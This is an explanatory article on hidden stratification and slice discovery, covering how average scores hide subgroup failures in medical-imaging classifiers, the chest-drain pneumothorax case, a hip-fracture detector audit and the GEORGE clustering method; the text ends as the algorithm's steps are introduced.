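# Hidden stratification and automated slice discovery: finding the subsets where a machine learning model fails

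## How an average score hides a concentrated failure

Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class of data contains unlabelled subclasses on which a machine learning model performs differently. For example, a model that detects lung cancer is trained on scans labelled only "lung cancer", though some of the tumours are solid and others subsolid, some central and others peripheral. The model may miss most tumours of an uncommon type and still earn a high average score, and without finer labels its developers cannot see the failure in their results. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Slice discovery methods search for such failures automatically. They take a trained model and labelled examples and return groups on which the model seems to do badly, without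 anyone specifying the groups beforehand.

*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains superclasses and subclasses with a classifier that separates cats from dogs. "Cat" and "dog" are superclasses, the coarse labels on which the model trains. Persians, Siamese, Labradors and Chihuahuas are subclasses, which the labels omit. A slice is broader than a subclass and can be any subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night. Some papers say "blindspot" or "subgroup" instead. An error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse than it does overall. Error slices persist even in better models. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites recent skin-lesion classifiers that consistently do worse on melanoma, the minority class, across standard benchmarks.

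### The arithmetic of an average

Most classifiers learn by average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function gives each training example a number for how wrong the model's prediction is, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the mean of those numbers small. Testing usually ends in a mean as well. If the test data divide into slices that do not overlap, and slice *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the data and has error rate *e*ₖ, then the overall error rate is

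*e* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ

Average accuracy weights each slice by its frequency in the test set. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, of which 200 (2%) belong to one slice, and a model is right on 99% of the cases outside the slice but only 50% of those inside. It makes 98 errors on the 9,800 cases outside and 100 on the 200 inside, for a total of 198 errors and an accuracy of 98.02%. That is less than one percentage point below the score of a model with 99% accuracy on every slice.

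The same formula limits how high a slice's error rate can be for a given average. No term in the sum is negative, so a slice's frequency *p* times its error rate cannot exceed the overall error *e*. The slice's error rate is therefore at most *e*/*p*, or 1 if *p* is no greater than *e*. With an overall error of 5%, the error rate can reach 10% in a slice holding half the data, 50% in a slice holding a tenth, and 100% in a slice holding a twentieth or less.

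Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, study the general version of this bound, the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. They also set a maximum acceptable loss and ask how small a subpopulation can be before its average loss could exceed that limit. For the model with 98.02% accuracy and a limit of 10% error, the average alone gives a threshold of 19.8%, so any slice smaller than about a fifth of the data could have an error rate above 10%.

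Some subset always reaches the ceiling, though, because the set of all the model's mistakes is itself a subset, with an error rate of 100%. Sohoni and colleagues therefore call it "fairly pessimistic" to demand good performance on all possible subsets. Li and colleagues consider only subpopulations defined by attributes the user chooses, such as age and race. The ceiling limits how concentrated a failure can be, but whether errors are concentrated in a group that a person could describe has to be tested on data. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) found such a group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their hair-colour classifier was 98.2% accurate on people without blond hair, but 75.7% accurate on a slice of women in photographs with a twentieth-century look.

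Medical studies often report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. It is also an average, taken over pairs of positive and negative cases. If 90% of the diseased patients have a common form of the disease with an AUC of 0.98, and the other 10% have a rare form with an AUC of 0.70 against the same healthy patients, the overall AUC is 0.952.

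### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trace weak performance on a subset to four causes: rarity, subtle features, poor labels and spurious correlates. They tested the effect of rarity on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 photographs in 20 superclasses, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the superclass labels alone, then trained it again after deleting 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the marine-mammal superclass fell only from 69% to 65%. Dolphins make up a fifth of that superclass, so their 14-point drop accounts for 2.8 points of the superclass's four-point drop.

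Training on average loss makes this outcome likely. A subclass with 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in the mean, so a change that improves the other 99% of cases by 0.6 points improves the mean even if it worsens the subclass by 50. Sohoni and colleagues analyse a simple statistical model in which a classifier attains a low average loss while misclassifying its rare subclasses.

Rarity does not fully explain these gaps, because CIFAR-100's subclasses are equally common in the original dataset and accuracy on the worst of them was still more than 30 points below that of its superclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether chance could explain such gaps by shuffling the subclass labels within each superclass, which reduced the variance in accuracy between subclasses by 66% on average. Accuracy therefore varies far more between real subclasses than between random groups, though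 chance produces some variation too.

Poor labels cause similar damage. In another run, the researchers replaced the labels of 25% of the training pictures in one subclass with random wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains, compared with five for their superclass, and by five points on dolphins, compared with two for theirs. Label errors also tend to cluster in practice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of annotators from one country labelling another country's street signs.

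The evidence for subtle features comes from a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of those a radiologist had classed as subtle. There were only 38 subtle fractures, of which it missed about four, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. A subset can also have more than one cause of poor performance. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease was the most common abnormality they examined, yet the model's AUC for it was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of the cases had originally been labelled abnormal. Metal implants were much rarer but had an AUC of 0.98, presumably because metal is easy to see on an X-ray.

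A spurious correlate is a feature that tends to occur with the label in the data but is not a sign of what the label means. Dermatologists, for example, often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before photographing it. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe melanoma detectors that came to rely on the ink and did worse on unmarked lesions. A chest X-ray model similarly relied on the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Such reliance produces errors where the feature and the label disagree. A model that relies on ink tends to miss melanomas without it and raise false alarms on harmless moles that have it.

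Eyuboglu and colleagues sort error slices into rare, correlation and noisy-label slices. They have no separate category for subtle features, perhaps for convenience, since an experimenter can easily delete examples or corrupt labels but cannot easily make a tumour harder to see. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses a different division, which includes the extreme case of an attribute that is missing from the training data and appears only in testing.

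### Why the usual test does not reveal it

Developers normally test a model on data kept out of training, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples but does little against hidden stratification. A random tenth of a dataset has the same coarse labels, low frequencies of rare subclasses and accidental correlations as the rest. If no label records treatment, developers cannot compute accuracy on untreated patients. A model that relies on purple ink to detect melanoma will score well if the two also occur together in the test images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such test results "falsely reassuring". Ten times as many test images from the same source would make 98.02% a more precise estimate of the average but would not show where the errors lie.

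The test labels may also be wrong in the same places as the training labels, in which case a model is marked correct for repeating the annotators' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a survey of ten widely used benchmark datasets, warns that such errors can mislead practitioners about which model is best.

One remedy is to record more about each case. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for using metadata, such as patient demographics and scanning equipment, to identify the relevant subsets, and for evaluating the model separately on each. This works for the subsets that somebody thought to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that it misses failures caused by properties of the image signal itself, which clinical records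 do not contain.

### Embeddings and clusters

To search for a slice that nobody has labelled, an algorithm needs a measure of how similar inputs are. Slice discovery methods mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works poorly because moving the same dog a little to the left changes nearly every pixel. The embedding can come from the model under examination, since similar inputs tend to have similar representations in a neural network's final hidden layer, the last stage before its output (d'Eon et al., 2021, *The Spotlight*). It can also come from a separate network trained on a large general collection of images.

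Clustering then divides the points into groups. The k-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. A Gaussian mixture model represents the data as *k* overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. The probability that a point belongs to a given cloud is the cloud's weight times its density at that point, divided by the sum of the same product over all clouds. Konforti and colleagues' 2026 method still uses a Gaussian mixture.

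Neither technique is guaranteed to isolate the group that matters. Both fit their clusters by optimising a sum over all the points, so a small group has little weight in the result, just as it has little weight in an average score. Clustering also cannot separate inputs that the embedding places together. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes this as a paradox, because training leads a deep network to discard variation irrelevant to its task, and that variation may define the slice.

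### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues formally define the task as taking a trained classifier *h* and a labelled dataset of pairs (*x*, *y*) and producing a set of slicing functions. Each function takes a pair and returns 1 if the example belongs to its slice and 0 if it does not. The dataset should exclude the model's training examples because, as Yu and colleagues explain, deep networks fit those almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes carry little information.

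A useful slice must meet two requirements. The first is underperformance, which Yu and colleagues write as

E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε

In words, the mean loss inside the slice must exceed the mean loss over all the data by more than a chosen margin ε. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead compare the slice with the data outside it. For a slice of frequency *p*, the gap between the slice and all the data is (1 − *p*) times the gap between the slice and the rest, so the choice matters only for large slices. In the worked example, the two versions give 48.02 and 49 points.

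The other requirement, coherence, is the degree to which the members of a slice share one concept that a person can name. It is much harder to put into a formula. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing methods on slices whose members they already know. They count a true slice as found if more than a fraction β of the examples that some slicing function selects belong to it. In practice they report precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked members of a discovered slice that belong to the true one. For a slice that makes up 2% of the data, ten random examples would score 0.02 on average. Precision-at-10 does not measure how much of the true slice a method recovers, since a method scores 1.0 if its top ten examples are correct, even when the true slice has 200 members.

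Underperformance is not enough, because a random sample of the model's errors has 0% accuracy and may still reveal little about the slice. In the worked example, the sample would be informative, since 100 of the 198 errors come from the slice and someone looking at 20 errors would see about ten from it. But if accuracy outside the slice were 95% instead of 99%, the slice would account for 100 of 590 errors, and the same person would see three or four of them among 16 or 17 unrelated mistakes. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) used random misclassified images as the baseline in a study with human participants, on the grounds that such a set is "unlikely to be coherent".

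Examining a model's worst errors instead of random ones does not reliably reveal a subset where it fails. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the faces on which a gender classifier had the highest loss, they found a mix of covered faces, bad lighting, blur and poor framing. In another of their tests, nearly all the highest-loss product reviews were mislabelled. Yu and colleagues had mixed results. Sorting by loss showed no visible pattern for a model that detects objects in driving scenes, but among CelebA images labelled as not blond, it surfaced women with brown hair and women whose blond hair had been mislabelled.

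Coherence without underperformance is no more useful. A cluster of correctly classified dogs is coherent but contains no failure, so a method has to look for both properties at once. *AIA²* (2026) notes that clustering text by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering by the model's predictions alone groups unrelated inputs. It therefore joins the numbers representing each text's content end to end with the model's predictions, applies a weight to the predictions, and clusters the result.

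Researchers do not entirely agree on what makes a slice coherent. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) defines a slice as coherent if the model's predictions on it are wrong for the same reasons, which the method judges by whether the same training examples influenced them. A set of night-time street photographs passes the usual test because it has an obvious name, but it would fail this paper's test if darkness caused half of the errors and headlight glare caused the other half.

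## The chest X-ray model that relied on chest drains

Hidden stratification is an old problem, though its name is fairly recent. Geneticists had used the term for unrecognised variation within a population, and epidemiologists speak of "spectrum effects" when a diagnostic test works better on some kinds of patient than on others. Some medical AI developers had already checked their models on subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite one team that reported results for its diabetic eye disease detector at different levels of severity and pupil dilation. Another team's brain bleed detector did much worse on one type of bleed when a second type was also present. However, a well-known 2017 study of skin cancer had labels for more than 2,000 diagnostic categories but reported results only for the broadest ones.

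Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon, Carneiro and Ré, of the University of Adelaide and Stanford, released their study as a preprint in 2019 and published the full paper in 2020. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, supplied many of the finer labels on which the results depend. The study compares three ways of finding a subset on which a model fails: labelling subclasses in advance, having an expert review the model's errors, and clustering. All three use only the test data, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

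### Three ways of looking

The researchers call labelling subclasses in advance "schema completion", a schema being the list of labels that a dataset uses. An expert lists the clinically or visually distinct subclasses of a disease and labels each test case to match, and the developers then measure how the model performs on each subclass. A professional body could agree on such a list once and ask all developers to report against it. But the list can only include subclasses that its writers think of, and it can go out of date when a new treatment changes how patients look on an X-ray.

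Cost is another obstacle. *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, an essay for general readers by Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, points out that a test set with enough cases of every subtype would have to be larger than the training set. They propose testing only "subsets of concern", where a model is likely to do badly and a mistake would be dangerous. For a fracture detector, those would include subtle fractures.

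In error auditing, an expert looks for a recognisable kind of case that is more common among the model's mistakes than among its correct predictions. The expert does not need to guess the subclasses beforehand, and only subclasses that look suspicious need labels. But the method depends on what one person notices in a limited number of images. If a subset is rare, the model can fail on nearly all of it and still produce too few errors for the expert to see a pattern.

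The researchers call their third approach algorithmic measurement. A program, usually a clustering algorithm, divides the test cases into groups, and any group with an unusually high error rate may correspond to an unlabelled subclass. A person still has to examine the group to work out what its members share.

### Hip fractures and limb X-rays

To audit the hip-fracture detector by schema completion, a radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and by how far the broken bone had shifted. The detector did worse on subtle fractures and also on cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Its sensitivity, the share of fractures it detected, was 91.1% for cervical fractures and 98.1% overall. Only 81 of the fractures (13%) were cervical, but they accounted for about seven of the roughly twelve that the detector missed.

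Rarity alone probably does not explain this. Subtrochanteric fractures, which lie lower on the bone, were even rarer, and the detector found 95.7% of them. That figure is uncertain, though, because it reflects only one or two misses among 29 cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found statistically significant differences in sensitivity but not in AUC, so computing an AUC for each subclass would not have made the problem clear. AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, whereas sensitivity also depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector reports a fracture. At a threshold low enough to flag half of the unbroken hips as fractured, the detector found essentially all the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones. It therefore ranked most cervical fractures above a typical healthy hip, but scored some of them below its normal threshold.

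The limb X-rays come from MURA, a public collection. The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. In the 2019 preprint, the model's AUC was 0.98 for metal implants but only 0.86 for fractures, even though fractures were more common (30% of cases against 11%) and more accurately labelled. The original annotators had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, compared with 85% of the implants. A developer who knew only how common each subclass was and how accurate its labels were would have wrongly expected the model to do better on fractures.

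The failure on degenerative disease is larger, but the researchers doubt that it matters much to patients, because worn joints are rarely a surprise or an emergency. They suggest that radiologists often leave such findings out of their reports for this reason, which would also explain why the labels were so poor. We can't tell whether a performance gap is dangerous from its size alone.

### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

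A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors can treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health released CXR14 (also called NIH-CXR14), a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software extracted labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, from the radiologists' written reports. The labels do not record whether the patient had a chest drain. The researchers examined a public reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on this collection that its developers said matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia.

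A radiologist reviewed examples of the model's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled which test cases had drains so that the team could measure the difference. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for the original network, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold where the model would falsely flag half of the patients without a pneumothorax, it still missed 15% of the undrained cases, compared with 1% of the drained ones.

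The cases without a drain matter most. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, so doctors learn nothing new from an alert. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and a detector is useful mainly because it might find one that doctors have not yet seen. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who no longer needed detecting. The researchers say they could easily imagine a regulator approving a model on such a score, because the test images reflected the real mix of patients.

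Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon generalise the point with an imaginary cancer test. Suppose doctors and an AI system both detect 95% of cancers, and 5% of cancers are an aggressive type for which any delay shortens the patient's life. Doctors' training focuses disproportionately on the aggressive type, so most of the cancers they miss will be slow-growing. Training a model with the single label "cancer" penalises it equally for missing either type, so the 5% of cancers it misses could all be aggressive.

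The published pneumothorax figures are not quite consistent. If the calculations all used the same images as negatives, the overall AUC must be the mean of the two subclass AUCs, weighted by how common each subclass is. With drains in 80% of cases, that gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87. Similarly, the weighted mean of the sensitivities is 0.96, but the reported figure is 0.94. Both overall figures would fit if about 60% of the cases had drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) supports a share of that size, listing drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) in the collection's official test set. The 2020 study may have used a different test set, or different negatives for each subclass, but its text does not make this clear. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77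 remains in either case, but the 80% figure is best treated with caution.

The study also compared positive predictive value, the share of the model's alarms that were correct, which was 90% for cases with drains and 60% for cases without. This comparison is weaker than it looks because positive predictive value rises with the number of true cases. Suppose both percentages count the same false alarms. A value of 60% means three correct alarms for every two false ones. If drained cases were four times as common as undrained ones and the model detected both at the same rate, there would be twelve correct alarms for the same two false ones, or 86%. Most of the difference could then come from the number of drained cases alone.

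### How much of the gap comes from the drain

The model could have scored lower on undrained cases even if it ignored drains, because those cases may have been harder on average. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have widened the gap between drained and undrained cases. The clearest test of whether the model relied on drains would be to add a drain to an X-ray, or remove one, while leaving the lung unchanged.

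Other groups have since found the same pattern with different models and data. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax images and 300 images with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. With their largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.81 when half did, and 0.77 when none did. On images from CXR14, for which they used Oakden-Rayner's drain labels, the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

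Their design maximizes the effect of any reliance on drains. None of the negative images had a drain, so in the test with drained cases a model could have separated the two groups perfectly by looking only for a drain. In a hospital, some patients still have a drain after the pneumothorax has cleared, and a model that relies on drains will raise false alarms for them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues hoped to develop ways of adding and removing such features, which would help separate the effect of the drain from the difficulty of the case.

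Newer types of model still have this problem. CLIP trains a model on pairs of images and texts, such as X-rays and their reports, instead of a fixed list of labels. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-based models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and all six did worse on images without drains.

The gap is not always large, however. Pedersen and colleagues froze the image network from MedCLIP, one of those six models, and trained a simple classifier on its output. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap may be small partly because they divided the negative images by drain as well as the positive ones. Within each group, either every image had a drain or none did, so the drain could not help the classifier tell sick patients from healthy ones. Errors in the drain labels could also have contributed, since software had labelled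 the negative images and had missed a drain in three of the five that the researchers inspected.

Pedersen and colleagues also looked for reliance on drains inside the network by attaching a classifier to each of its successive stages. Confidence in pneumothorax cases stayed low through most of the network and rose sharply near the end. An earlier study had found a similar late rise in networks trained on images containing an artificial red square. This is rather weak evidence of reliance on drains, because confidence also rose for pneumothorax cases without a drain.

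Labelling drains was easy once the audit had singled them out. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two authors without medical backgrounds studied some guidelines and then annotated CXR14 images. Both were certain about 3,543 of the 3,709 images they looked at. A drain detector trained on their labels had an AUC of 0.92 on other images they had labelled and 0.90 on a set labelled by a radiologist. It had been harder to discover that drains were worth labelling, which took a radiologist's review of the errors.

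### Could clustering have found the drains?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether a simple algorithm could have done the radiologist's work. They took the test images of a single superclass, such as all the pneumothorax cases, and represented each by the output of the network's final hidden layer. They then ran k-means with two, three, four and five clusters. In each run, they considered only clusters with more than 100 members and picked the pair with the largest difference in error rate. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. They could then compare how common each known subclass was in the high-error and low-error clusters.

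| Superclass and subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: chest drains | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 carnivores: bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 outdoor scenes: forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 household objects: lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Limb abnormalities: metal implants | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Limb abnormalities: degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

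The method worked well on the chest X-rays, where about 83% of the images in the high-error cluster had no drain. The CIFAR-100 clusters were much less pure. Bears were six times as common in the high-error cluster as in the low-error one, but other carnivores made up nearly two-thirds of the high-error cluster.

On the limb X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the subclasses. Degenerative disease, on which the model had its lowest AUC, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Metal implants, the easiest abnormality for the model, were slightly more common in the high-error cluster. The researchers had no labels that could explain how the clusters differed, and a user looking for the model's weakness would have learned little from the clusters.

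Even for the successful result, the researchers scored the clusters using their existing knowledge of the drains. A user without drain labels would have had to notice that something was missing from a set of X-rays, which is harder than spotting an object they have in common. The minimum cluster size of 100 also rules out small slices. Neither the 38 subtle hip fractures nor the 81 cervical ones could have formed their own cluster, even though the hip detector was most likely to miss these fractures.

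The paper calls the technique "only a first attempt" and leaves open whether such clusters would be useful in practice for finding important subclasses or retraining a model. Sohoni and colleagues, two of whom had worked on this study, later combined clustering with retraining, and other researchers have since tried to recover the drain slice with more elaborate methods.

### The audit of the hip-fracture detector

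In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) re-examined the hip-fracture detector much as a hospital might before adopting it. They first compared it with five radiologists on 200 fractures and 200 unbroken hips. The detector had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At its chosen threshold, it detected 95.5% of the fractures and cleared 99.5% of the unbroken hips. Both rates were higher than any of the radiologists achieved.

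The team then computed the AUC for subgroups it had defined in advance by sex, age and fracture type, and found nothing obviously wrong. The detector and the radiologists performed about equally well on cervical fractures. On subtle fractures, the detector scored 0.964 and the radiologists 0.982, but the sample included only nine such fractures. These results look more reassuring than the 2020 results for the same detector, perhaps because the sample was smaller and the comparison used AUC, which showed no significant difference in 2020 either.

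The review of individual errors was more informative. A radiologist examined all ten of the detector's mistakes on the 400 images. Hips with abnormal bones or joints seemed to come up too often, and nobody had included abnormal bones in the list of subgroups to check. The team searched the whole set and found six such cases, some with severe deformities of the head of the thigh bone and others with Paget's disease, a disorder that alters the internal structure of bone. The detector was wrong on three of the six, or 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

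Six images drawn at random from the 400 would contain three or more of the ten errors only about twice in 10,000 draws. This figure overstates the evidence because the radiologist chose the group after seeing the errors and could have noticed many other features instead. The auditors did not run significance tests on the subgroups, arguing that an audit is meant to find possible sources of harm, which further testing can confirm or dismiss.

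Another error surprised the auditors because the two parts of the bone were so far out of line that a doctor would be unlikely to miss the fracture. To look for an explanation, they used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The detector seemed to rely mainly on the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which forms part of a smooth curve that doctors also check for breaks. It often showed no response to the outer edge, even when the fracture was visible there. In the missed case, the displaced pieces may have lined up to form a false curve. The auditors caution that heat maps have known failings and that little can be learned from one error.

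The most serious practical problem appeared on 81 images from Stanford. The detector's AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the original result, but its sensitivity at the chosen threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so it would have missed one fracture in four. It still ranked fractures above healthy hips but gave all the images lower scores, and many fractures fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to discover this problem and choose a new threshold. The failure affected a whole hospital rather than a slice within the test data, but it was also undetectable from the overall AUC.

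### A model trained on 124 findings

One remedy for models that fail on subclasses their labels omit is to train them with more detailed labels. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray model whose training labels covered 124 findings, including chest drains. The Australian company Annalise.ai built the model and funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were employed by the company or seconded to it. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interests.

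Three specialist radiologists had labelled each of the 2,557 X-ray studies in the test set, with access to the patient's other scans and reports. The researchers distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which the heart and other central structures of the chest shift to one side. They computed the model's AUC on four subgroups: patients without a drain, patients without air under the skin, patients without fractures, and patients who were not upright for the X-ray. The first three subgroups each excluded patients with a feature that often accompanies a pneumothorax and that a model might use as a shortcut.

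For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains. For tension pneumothorax, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without drains. The largest drop was for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright, to 0.968. No subgroup had a gap close to the one in the CXR14 results.

The study treated a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, and a subgroup passed if its confidence interval excluded a drop that large. This standard is lenient for such an accurate model. With an AUC of 0.981, the model ranks a healthy patient above a sick one in 1.9% of pairs, and a drop of 0.05 would raise that to 6.9%. But the results for undrained patients were much more precise than the standard required. The confidence interval for simple pneumothorax ran from a drop of 0.002 to a gain of 0.011.

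The comparison also favours the model because Seah and colleagues computed the undrained score after removing every patient with a drain, including those without a pneumothorax. A model that relies on drains would raise false alarms for drained patients without a pneumothorax, so removing them would raise its score. Seah and colleagues also compared each subgroup with the full test set, which includes that subgroup, so any difference looks smaller than it would in a direct comparison with the drained patients.

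Neither choice can explain an AUC of 0.986, though. A model that recognised pneumothorax mainly by the drain would do badly on patients without drains, whatever the comparison. The small number of cases is a better reason for caution. Only 65 of the undrained patients had a simple pneumothorax and 39 a tension pneumothorax, and the authors warn that the study may have been too small to detect subtle differences. They report only AUC, so a loss of sensitivity at the working threshold, like the one in the hip-fracture detector, could have gone unnoticed. The test images also came from the same population as the training images.

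The researchers credit the detailed labels for the model's resilience, since training a model to report drains and pneumothorax separately could help it learn the difference between them. In support, they note that the patient's position, the only one of the four subgroup features missing from the 124 training labels, produced the largest drop in performance. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, which could explain the drop on its own. Separating the two explanations would have required a second model trained on the same images with only the pneumothorax label, which the study did not include.

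## GEORGE: clustering a classifier's own features

The chest X-ray model that Seah and colleagues tested was trained on labels for 124 findings, more than most developers could collect. GEORGE, a method from Stanford, needs only the coarse class labels. It clusters the examples of each class by how a trained classifier represents them, uses the clusters in place of the missing subclass labels, and trains a second classifier to do well on the worst cluster. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) explains why this should work and tests it on four image datasets.

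### Why average-loss training gives up on a rare subclass

Sohoni and colleagues assume a simple model of how labelled data are generated. Each example has several yes-or-no attributes, and every combination of attributes is a subclass. The attributes determine a set of numerical features, which follow bell curves, and a fixed function turns those features into an image. The label depends on only some of the attributes, and the others divide each class into hidden subclasses. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, the attributes are species and background, but the label records only the species. The bell curves make each subclass a meaningful group, unlike an arbitrary subset such as all the classifier's mistakes.

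In this model, a classifier can do badly on a subclass for two reasons. One is inherent hardness, the lowest worst-subclass error that any classifier of the chosen type could reach. It is above zero when the classes overlap, and only a more flexible type of classifier or more informative data can reduce it. The other is imbalance, where a good classifier exists but training on average loss does not produce it.

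An example in two dimensions shows how imbalance does this. Each class has a common subclass and a rare one, which makes up a fraction α of the class. Every subclass is a round cloud of points with standard deviation α, so the clouds tighten as α shrinks.

| Class | Subclass | Centre (x₁, x₂) | Share of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Common | (4, 4) | 1 − α |
| Positive | Rare | (−4, 2) | α |
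| Negative | Common | (−4, −4) | 1 − α |
| Negative | Rare | (4, −2) | α |

As α approaches zero, a linear classifier trained on average loss settles on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, the separating line farthest from the two common centres. This puts the rare positive centre on the negative side, since −4 + 2 = −2. Accuracy on the rare subclasses is O(α), at most a constant times α, so it falls towards zero along with their share. Minimising the loss on the worst subclass instead gives the line x₂ = x₁/4. All four centres are on the correct side of that line, about 2.9 units away, and worst-subclass accuracy is 1 − O(α).

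Average-loss training chooses the faulty line in this example because confident correct predictions have lower loss, and that line is further from the centres of the common subclasses. Suppose α is 1%, every point sits at the centre of its cloud, and the classifier's weight vector has length 1. The mean loss is then 0.020 for the line that misclassifies both rare subclasses and 0.053 for the line that misclassifies nothing. The faulty line has the lower loss whenever α is below about 3%. This threshold depends on the proof's limit on the size of the weights, and falls to about 0.1% for a vector of length 2.

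### Why an accuracy gap makes a subclass detectable

Training on the worst subclass requires subclass labels, which GEORGE has to estimate. Sohoni and colleagues argue that the subclasses that matter most should be distinguishable in the classifier's features. The prediction is a fixed function of those features, so the classifier would be equally accurate on two subclasses with the same feature distribution. If its accuracy differs between them, their feature distributions must differ too, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference.

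Suppose a class contains two equally common subclasses, and the model is 90% accurate on one and 60% accurate on the other. Splitting the class into correct and incorrect predictions roughly approximates the subclasses. The first subclass accounts for 60% of the correct predictions (0.9 out of 1.5), and the second accounts for 80% of the incorrect ones (0.4 out of 0.5).

The guarantee is fairly weak, though. Using this split to guess each example's subclass would give the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A rare subclass is harder to isolate. In the earlier example of a model with 98.02% accuracy, the failing slice accounted for about half of the errors, but half of its members were classified correctly and made up only 1% of the correct predictions.

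The argument also does not provide a cluster boundary or a name for the subclass. The features of two subclasses can differ on average but still overlap, leaving no gap for a clustering algorithm to find.

Later researchers have relied on the same link between errors and subclasses. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) calculate what happens to a model's errors when it mostly follows a spurious correlate. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. A model that followed the background 98% of the time would make about 72% of its errors on birds with the wrong background, 14 times their share of the data. *FACTS* (2023) deliberately trains a model to rely on the correlate as heavily as possible, so that the examples that break the pattern stand out, and only then searches for slices.

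### The algorithm

GEORGE has five steps:
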